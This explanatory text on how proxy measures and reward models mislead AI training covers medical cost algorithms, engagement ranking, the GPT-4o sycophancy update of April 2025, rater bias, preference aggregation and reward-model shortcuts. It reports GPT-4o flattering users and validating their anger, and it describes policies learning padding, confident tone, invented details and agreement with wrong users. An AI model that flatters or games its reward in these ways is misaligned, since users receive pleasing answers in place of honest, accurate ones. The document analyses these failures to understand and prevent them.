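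The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients with the same score. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs would understate how ill they were. When the researchers simulated a rule that treated equally ill patients equally, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

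The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-scoring group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent. A summary in NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that adding a prediction of chronic illnesses to the model reduced the racial bias by 84 per cent.

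The manufacturer had some reason to use cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker people do cost more on average. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because doctors can only diagnose patients they see, and people with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses. Still, it was a much better stand-in than cost, and the hospital already had the data.

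### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies train their ranking algorithms on enormous logs of behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. It treated engagement as a sign that the user wanted to see the tweet. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by asking the users.

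The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, covering the screen so that nobody could read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

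The algorithm's tweets expressed moderately more anger (0.47 standard deviations). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations each), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. Yet readers did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. They reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected more happiness but less anger, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back.

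This doesn't prove that the survey answers were right and the clicks wrong. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, and someone who says he dislikes political quarrels may still enjoy them. When Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets by what participants said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's own politics. A developer who replaces clicks with survey answers therefore gets a different set of faults, which may be easier to tolerate. The survey also took far more effort, since each participant had to answer questions about up to twenty tweets.

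### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of being useful or honest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both flattery and answers that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

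Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

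Before release, the update did well in automatic evaluations, though none of those used to decide a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the figures over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The developer Simon Willison considered this decision the biggest mistake (Willison, 2025).

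One reason the A/B test was falsely reassuring is that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn these clicks, then treated them as evidence that the training had worked. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, both the reward and the test results will improve as flattery increases. A test needs a different kind of record from the one used in training, and the closest OpenAI had was the testers' impressions.

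The case is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data alone than people often suppose, because OpenAI combined several changes and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The other changes included ones to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It promised to let qualitative concerns block future releases even when the A/B tests looked good.

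### What raters respond to

Ratings from paid raters are also a stand-in for the quality, because they record only what somebody thought after a short look at the answer. They do seem to avoid the problems above, since paid raters read the answer for its own sake and aren't enjoying an argument or protecting anyone's feelings.

Hosking and colleagues tested what affects such ratings. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. One group of crowdworkers then rated the answers overall, and another marked specific errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves. These were the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error:

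| Instruction on tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the answers by number of errors in the reverse order of the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors only because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

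The researchers' sample covered five writing styles (the other two were simple and complex language), so each figure in the last column probably rests on about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent would then be only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they describe their own marks as an estimate. The difference between the columns is much harder to explain away, at 22.4 percentage points for authoritative answers and only 5.4 for cautious ones.

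Raters also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgement of its details. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written to a different question. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question.

Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. That could mean raters reward confidence or that good answers sound confident. If raters reward confidence, training on their ratings will produce more confident answers, whether or not they are more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found some preliminary support for this. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. But the models differed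 in other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

Confidence is a confound, a feature that changes the ratings without changing the quality they are supposed to measure. Disagreement between raters is a separate problem and can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. Padmakumar and colleagues give the example of asking for the best season. If one annotator prefers autumn to summer, the reward model learns that autumn is the better answer, although many users would choose summer.

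Researchers asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, then compared the estimates with the predictions of a widely used reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for questions with a single correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several. The researchers had also expected a lower correlation when the two answers were paraphrases of each other, but it was 0.63, practically the same as for clearly different answers. These figures are rough because they rely on only three people guessing what others would prefer, but they suggest that one person's choice is a poor guide to users' preferences on matters of taste. That leaves the question of how to combine several people's choices.

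### How far better raters help

There is good evidence for part of the objection that these raters were rushed amateurs and that developers should pay for more time, more expertise and better tools. Given the rates paid and median earnings of over £13 an hour, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers checked more carefully and marked nearly five times as many factual errors in the ordinary answers. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of knowledge, or show how many errors they missed themselves.

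Selecting better crowdworkers has worked less well. The annotators in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* had passed a test of three real tasks, which the researchers graded by hand. Even so, their agreement on whether a summary contained any factual error was only 0.53. On errors that misrepresented something in the original article, agreement was 0.19, not far above chance.

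A checklist seems to help raters notice more. When Hosking and colleagues had people look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores followed the errors more closely. The researchers treat this as a bias because the list influenced what people cared about, but a developer who wants accuracy to count might welcome that influence. Raters may also have chosen their scores partly to be consistent with their earlier answers.

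Access to tools helps less on its own. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A language model could check the facts for them, but its explanations, like the answers themselves, can be convincing and wrong, and Hosking and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on such explanations.

Experts can also defer too much to a score they have been shown. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw extra information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol in the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Doctors had other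 constraints on enrolment, but their expertise did little to correct for the use of cost as the measure.

Since experts are expensive, a developer might have them check a small sample, estimate how many errors the lay raters miss, and adjust the lay ratings accordingly. This is risky because the share of errors that lay raters miss can vary with an answer's tone. The researchers marked about 1.8 times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers in cautious answers, 4.7 times as many in ordinary ones and 11 times as many in authoritative ones. An adjustment based on ordinary answers would be far too small for authoritative ones, and training on the ratings could well make the policy more authoritative. The experts would need to check new samples as the policy changed.

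## Combining dimensions and people into one score

Even excellent raters sometimes disagree, and an answer that does well on accuracy may do badly on clarity. Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so the company training the model has to combine the ratings. This can fail because no single number ranks the answers properly, or because a suitable number exists but nobody can work it out from the ratings. Collecting more ratings can't fix the first problem, and it can't fix the second if that kind of rating never contains enough information.

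### What a star rating contains

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how much information their numbers carry. On a nominal scale, such as bus routes, the numbers are only names. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, they give an order, but the gap between first and second may be much wider than the gap between second and third. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps between numbers mean equal differences in what is measured, but zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10.

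Averaging assumes at least an interval scale, and star ratings are only ordinal unless somebody shows otherwise. Suppose three tenants rate one answer 3, 3 and 3 stars and another 1, 4 and 5. The averages are 3 and 3.33, so the second answer ranks higher. But one star may mean the advice was dangerous, while three or more mean it was fairly good. If one to five stars are worth 0, 5, 8, 9 and 10 points, the averages become 8 and 6.33, and the first answer ranks higher.

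The median, or middle rating, favours the second answer on both sets of values because it depends only on the order of the ratings. It would therefore be the same even if the one-star advice had led to the tenant losing his home. Averages are safe when one answer gets higher ratings throughout, because that answer then has the higher average under any set of values that keeps the stars in order. In closer cases, each star rating may well have a correct value, but the ratings aren't enough to determine it.

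### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons avoid some of this trouble, because an annotator who picks the better of two answers doesn't have to use a scale. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns one answer's lead over another into a probability, then supplies the numbers. To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is larger the worse the model predicts the annotators' choices. For one comparison it is

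loss = −log(predicted probability of the annotator's choice)

If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other answer, the reward model gives that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

The scores have no fixed zero because only the differences between them matter. Their unit depends on how much annotators disagree. If every annotator prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap is best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty for large scores in its mathematical analysis.

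The scores also depend on an assumption about what people are judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that act over many steps, where people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the car hasn't hit anything yet, although most people would presumably prefer the second. The paper proves that even unlimited comparisons made according to the usual model may not identify the underlying reward, for instance if the choices contain no random error.

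Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to every tenant, while answer B is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest. B is worth 1 on average, so it is better than A. If B is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, it is worse than A on average. Annotators split evenly between A and B in both cases, so their comparisons cannot show which case is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many it receives.

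### Weighted sums

A common way to combine dimensions is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results, as a rubric does with its points. For accuracy and clarity, with a weight w between 0 and 1, this gives

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × clarity

Suppose three answers score (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9) on accuracy and clarity. With equal weights, they get 5.5, 5 and 5.5, so the balanced answer comes last. No other weighting puts it first. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the two lopsided answers get 2 + 7w and 9 − 7w. These add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more, while the balanced answer always gets 5.

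In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the general form of this problem. The Pareto front is the set of options that no alternative beats on one dimension without doing worse on another. Where the front curves inwards, no weighted sum ranks the options on that part first. A balanced answer with slightly higher scores would avoid this, since (6, 6) wins for any accuracy weight between 43 and 57 per cent.

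A better average across tenants doesn't justify the weighted sum, because each tenant reads only one answer. A policy that gave half the tenants the (9, 2) answer and half the (2, 9) answer would average 5.5 on both dimensions, which beats 5 on both. But a tenant who can't follow his accurate answer isn't helped by someone else getting a clear one.

The problem comes from adding these particular scores, and a different way of combining them into one number would avoid it. Multiplying accuracy by clarity gives 18, 25 and 18, so the balanced answer wins. Multiplying two scores ranks the answers the same way as adding their logarithms, so the result depends on whether the company adds the raw scores or a compressed version of them. If the scores are only ordinal, they provide no basis for choosing between the two versions.

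Dimensions with equal weights can also have unequal influence on the combined score. If every answer scores between 8 and 9 on accuracy but between 1 and 10 on clarity, clarity decides nearly every comparison. *GDPO* addresses this by putting each dimension on a common scale before adding them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists GDPO among current methods, most of which still reduce several rewards to one, some with fixed weights and some with weights that change during training.

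A reward model fitted to overall preferences computes a similar sum internally, with weights that nobody chose. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probing Preference Representations* that a typical reward model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, which its last layer multiplies by learned weights and adds up. They trained small classifiers to predict separate dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, from these lists. For two of the reward models, the classifiers told helpful answers from unhelpful ones about equally well (71.1 and 71.7 per cent correct). But when telling harmful answers from harmless ones, they were correct 90.9 per cent of the time for one model and 54.5 per cent for the other, a difference that the models' single scores would not have shown.

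### Thresholds, priorities and minimum rules

Other rules treat the same three answers differently:

| Rule | Winner among (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9) | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (9, 2) and (2, 9) tie | Clarity can make up for any amount of inaccuracy |
| Highest accuracy with clarity of at least 5 | (5, 5) | An answer with clarity of 4.9 loses, however accurate it is |
| Accuracy first, clarity only to break ties | (9, 2) | A tiny gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of clarity |
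| Highest minimum | (5, 5) | (5, 9) is no better than (5, 5) |
| Separate scores | None | Somebody still has to choose |

Thresholds suit dimensions on which a low score ruins the answer. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a method that maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable limits. Such a limit protects every answer only if it applies to each one rather than to the average. If the tenants' answers only need an average clarity of 5, the most accurate policy gives four tenants in seven the (9, 2) answer and the others the (2, 9) answer. Average accuracy is then 6, compared with 5 for the balanced answer, but more than half the tenants get advice they can hardly follow.

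A strict order of priority, or lexical order, works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number cannot represent some preferences of this kind. One example is ranking by accuracy first and clarity second when both can take any value on a continuous scale. Each level of accuracy would need its own separate range of numbers to hold all the levels of clarity, and there are too many levels of accuracy to fit. If both are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, 11 × accuracy + clarity gives exactly the right order.

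Developers sometimes give one quality only approximate priority over another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training for search agents, which look up information before answering. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material, where both scores run from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer therefore always earns more than a completely wrong one, but a partly correct answer can earn less than a worse one with a better search. An answer score of 0.5 with no search progress gives a reward of 0.5, while an answer score of 0.3 with a perfect search gives 0.55. The search score also gives the policy something to learn from when all its answers to a question are equally good.

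A minimum rule scores an answer by its weakest dimension. This requires scores that are comparable across dimensions, since the company has to know whether a 4 for clarity is worse than a 5 for accuracy. During training, improving an answer's other qualities doesn't raise the reward until the weakest one improves. This may be right for medical advice, where one serious defect can ruin an answer, but it seems a poor way to encourage an unusual and brilliant poem.

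Keeping the scores separate postpones the decision about how to weight them. *MAVIS* (2025) describes a system with one model for each objective, which lets the user set the weights when asking a question. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) instead proposes training a small collection of policies for different weights. With either method, a tenant who wants detail and one who wants simplicity can get different answers. But both methods still combine the scores by a weighted sum, so changing the weights won't make the (5, 5) answer score highest.

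### Fifty-one people against forty-nine

A single score has to combine different people's rankings as well as different dimensions. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. The company shows each pair of answers to 100 annotators, split in these proportions, and fits a Bradley-Terry score to each answer. The best fit puts B 0.71 points above A, although a majority of annotators prefer A to B.

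| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The loss reaches its minimum when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. B won 49 comparisons against A and all 100 against C, for a total of 149, while A won 51 against each of the others, for a total of 102. The scores reproduce these totals, though not every row of the table. For B, they predict 67 wins against A and 82 against C, which also add up to 149. An answer with more total wins must therefore get a higher score.

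This is how the Borda count works, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model's ranking matches the Borda count in general if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the data are unlimited. They call the cause hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive. In this example it is the annotator's group, but it could also be the annotator's instructions or mood. Real datasets rarely contain all pairs equally often, so the Borda count is only a guide to what a commercial reward model does.

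B may deserve to win as the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 per cent rank A last. C's influence seems harder to defend. If the company had never collected C, A would have scored slightly above B. The order of A and B thus depends on an answer that nobody ranks first, and in practice on which answers the language model happened to write.

The Borda count can also give too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a slight annoyance but may keep poorer students from being able to afford college. Mentioning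 the grant would give users a greater average benefit, but comparisons don't record how much each user benefits.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when one dataset mixes two objectives. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer and others in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then used the models to score safe and harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. Each jailbreak had one answer of each kind.

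| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that is both helpful and harmful gets a wide range, and the developer can use the low end as the reward. In the more successful version, using the low end reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, while agreement about helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent. The method doesn't need a record of which objective each annotator used. But the researchers tested only how the reward models chose between existing answers, and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

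The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 51 per cent in the earlier example pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then their favourite, A, wins 102 comparisons, while C wins 100 and B only 98. A crowdworker paid by the answer has little reason to lie, but a group of users who wanted to influence a chatbot through its feedback buttons might.

### Where Arrow's theorem applies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some of these difficulties affect every voting rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: it puts A above B if everybody does, it decides between A and B using only how people rank those two, and no single person always gets their way.

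The theorem applies to a reward model trained on many people's comparisons, because the model's scores always produce a complete ranking and the comparisons record only which answer each person preferred, not by how much. The Borda count violates the condition that the ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, as the effect of C showed. Majority votes on each pair satisfy this condition but may not produce a ranking. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which is a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

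Arrow's theorem also applies to dimensions if each one only ranks the answers. Giving accuracy strict priority makes it a dictator in the theorem's sense, because the more accurate of two answers always ranks higher. A developer might accept this more readily than giving one person the same power.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if there are only two answers, or if the company trains separate models for groups that want different things. Some rules also work when preferences have a simple pattern. For example, if the answers differ only in length, and everyone likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority votes produce no circles. The theorem also covers only rankings. If the company knew how much each answer benefited each person, on a scale that meant the same for everyone, it could add up the benefits, but such a scale would be hard to obtain.

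When annotators disagree because one of them has a fact wrong, such as believing in a law that doesn't exist, the company should correct the error before counting votes. For the remaining disagreements, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest first training a model to predict what share of people prefer each answer, and then choosing the voting rule. The company could then change the rule without collecting new data, and would at least have chosen it deliberately.

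### Whether one number can be enough

Reinforcement learning rests on a broader version of the same assumption. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising such a reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels. The program AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned new openings and tactics in Go.

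Silver and colleagues think that a single reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, and that human feedback can provide the reward for fuzzy goals such as "I'll know it when I see it". But the rules of Go already define winning, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence that anyone can construct the right reward for helpfulness. Silver and colleagues also suggest that many different rewards might produce much the same abilities. If so, we couldn't tell from a system's abilities whether it had learned from the right reward.

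Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum misses some good compromises, and that an agent which sees only the total cannot easily adapt when priorities change. An agent that learns about each objective separately keeps information that the total discards, so it can switch to new priorities almost at once. They also argue that animals have no single objective, since they must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. Even so, an animal with many drives does one thing at a time, so it needs some way to settle conflicts between them, as does an agent with separate rewards.

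*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and proves that a numerical reward can represent that preference if and only if it satisfies five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Preferences that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict on every pair, even if it is a tie | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
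| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Majority votes that form a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options equally with a third doesn't change their order | A minimum for average clarity |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | A strict priority for accuracy |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them but not reverse it | Choosing a different action each time |

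The same three answers show how a limit on the average breaks independence. Suppose the company wants the highest accuracy with an average clarity of at least 5. It prefers (5, 5) to (9, 2), because a clarity of 2 is too low. Now suppose half the tenants get (2, 9), and the company chooses which of the other two answers to give the rest. The averages are (3.5, 7) with (5, 5) and (5.5, 5.5) with (9, 2). Both are clear enough, so the company now chooses (9, 2) for its higher average accuracy. No score for individual answers can produce this reversal. If every answer had to reach 5 for clarity, the company could subtract a large penalty from the score of any answer that fell short.

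Bowling and colleagues treat goals that break these conditions as outside the scope of the reward hypothesis. One could equally conclude that the conditions are too strict, since a company could sensibly want a minimum for average clarity. The theorem identifies which condition each side must defend or reject, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had earlier found goals that no reward of the usual kind can express. In one example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. The reward for a step depends only on where the robot is and what it does next. If always going north and always going east both earn the maximum, so does going north from some squares and east from others. A similar problem arises if a writer may use British or American spelling but must be consistent.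 An evaluator can enforce this if it sees the whole text, but not if it sees one word at a time.

Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to the condition on time, and note that a suitable record of what has happened can fix them. Another remedy is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out almost any set of acceptable policies, if those policies involve no random choices. Goals can also be stated in a logical language. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one such language can express an ordering that ordinary rewards cannot, but it can only sort predictable behaviour into two classes, so it cannot rank three policies as good, better and best.

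Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It works for a small, fully known environment in which the designer has already specified which behaviour is acceptable. A company that wants helpful answers has no such list, and the purpose of using an evaluator is to avoid having to write one. Even if the company could prove that helpfulness satisfies all five conditions, it would still have to find the reward, which is harder.

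### Answers that are on a par

Philosophers also dispute completeness, the condition that requires a verdict on every pair. Suppose a housing lawyer compares a blunt, detailed answer with a brief, kind one and, after careful thought, considers neither better. A colleague then slightly improves the detailed answer by adding the tribunal's opening hours. If the original answers had been equal, the improved one would be better than the kind one. But the lawyer still considers neither better, so the original answers seem not to have been equal.

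The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this "small-improvement argument" to conclude that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". To show that they are still comparable, she starts with a kind but terrible answer, which is clearly worse than the detailed one. A series of tiny improvements could turn it into the good kind answer, and Chang finds it implausible that any one of them could make two comparable things incomparable.

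John Broome and other philosophers reply that "better" is vague. There may be no definite fact about which answer is better, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, the lawyer's hesitation doesn't show that neither answer is better. Chang's tiny steps also resemble the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where no single grain seems to make the difference. Chang answers that people can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, but a hard choice between two good options still seems to require reasons.

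The dispute affects whether a suitable score exists. A number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so no score can represent two answers that are on a par. If "better" is merely vague, several different scores may be equally acceptable, and the company can choose one of them as long as it doesn't treat small differences in score as facts about which answer is better.

Comparisons would not show which view is right. Suppose annotators split evenly between the detailed and the kind answer, and between the improved and the kind answer, while 95 per cent prefer the improved answer to the original detailed one. Bradley-Terry scores cannot fit all three results, and the best fit predicts that 66 per cent will choose the improved answer over the kind one. Parity or vagueness could produce this pattern, but it would also appear if half the annotators always wanted detail and half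 always wanted kindness, without hesitation. To tell opposite tastes from hesitation, the company would have to show each annotator all three pairs and allow the reply that neither answer is better.

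## What a learned evaluator responds to

Annotators have biases, such as trusting a confident tone, but a reward model can also learn shortcuts from annotators who are always right.

### Why a reward model uses length

Suppose the company has 1,000 pairs of answers to tenants' questions. In each pair, one answer gets the law right and the other gets it wrong. The annotators, all housing lawyers, always choose the right one. Getting the law right usually takes more explanation, so the right answer is the longer one in 700 of the pairs.

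A reward model that detected only length would agree with the lawyers on 70 per cent of the pairs. It would score the longer answer 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a 70 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. A better reward model might recognise the correct law in 400 pairs on common topics, but not in the other 600. If it gave equal scores in those 600 and ties were broken at random, it would agree with the lawyers on about 700 pairs in total. If it favoured the longer answer there, and length predicted the lawyers' choices as well in those pairs as in the rest, it would agree on 820.

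Training a reward model reduces its errors, so this one will learn to score longer answers higher. Training a policy against it then makes padding more likely, even though padding doesn't make the answers more legally accurate.

The data may not even determine which clue the reward model uses. Suppose that the longer answer in every pair also has headings and the shorter one never does. Several scoring rules then fit all 1,000 pairs equally well, but they disagree about an answer that is long and has no headings:

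| Scoring rule | Lead of a long answer with headings over a short, plain one | Lead of a long answer without headings over a short, plain one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 points for length | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 points for headings | 0.85 | 0 |
| Half of that for each | 0.85 | 0.43 |

More pairs of the same kind would not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions can explain the same preferences, however large the sample. Only pairs that separate the two features, such as a long answer without headings against a short one with them, could show which rule is right.

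The reward model also learns simple features more easily. In the example, 700 pairs push it towards favouring length and 300 push it the other way, so it quickly learns to prefer length. The law on deposit deadlines might matter in five pairs and the law on repairs in another five, so the model has to learn each from very little data.

Real datasets are less lopsided than this one. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a language model, applying the principle that longer is better, matched about 57 per cent of people's choices in two large datasets. That corresponds to a lead of less than 0.3 points, but a policy can gain that lead on every question by writing longer answers.

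Length is also a partly valid clue to quality. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained policies on simple reward formulas and scored the results with a stronger reward model that they had not used in training. When the formula counted only words, the stronger model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steeply. The steep fall disappeared when they multiplied length by measures of variety and relevance to the question. For questions with a fixed answer, the most reliable formula also rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead of length. A few crude features were therefore enough to score well with a strong reward model, though that model may itself have been biased towards length.

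### Shortcuts in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models at or near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one from the OpenAssistant project. Most of the tests used questions with a known answer, so the researchers could change one feature of a response while keeping it correct.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). An unbiased reward model should score the padded version above the wrong answer as often as it does the shorter correct one. The older model favoured the padded version, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to put a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. The newer models' developers had curated the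 training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. But one of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on a broad benchmark (a correlation of 0.27), so the direction of a length bias can depend on the questions.

A learned evaluator can respond to formatting that people are unlikely to check. In an audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers rewrote answers without changing their length and scored them with the same Skywork model. Ten of the 17 features tested raised the reward model's scores, although a leading language model used as a judge rated them unfavourably. These ten included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

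A confident tone has a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by 22.6 per cent on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models usually scored the one without the hedge higher. A policy trained on such scores could learn to omit that the rule depends on where the tenant lives.

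The same researchers tested the effect of agreement with the user by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. An ideal evaluator would still score the correct answer highest, whatever the user suggested.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
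|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The AllenAI model scores almost perfectly when tested only with users who are right. Its score with users who are wrong suggests that much of this success comes from agreeing with the user.

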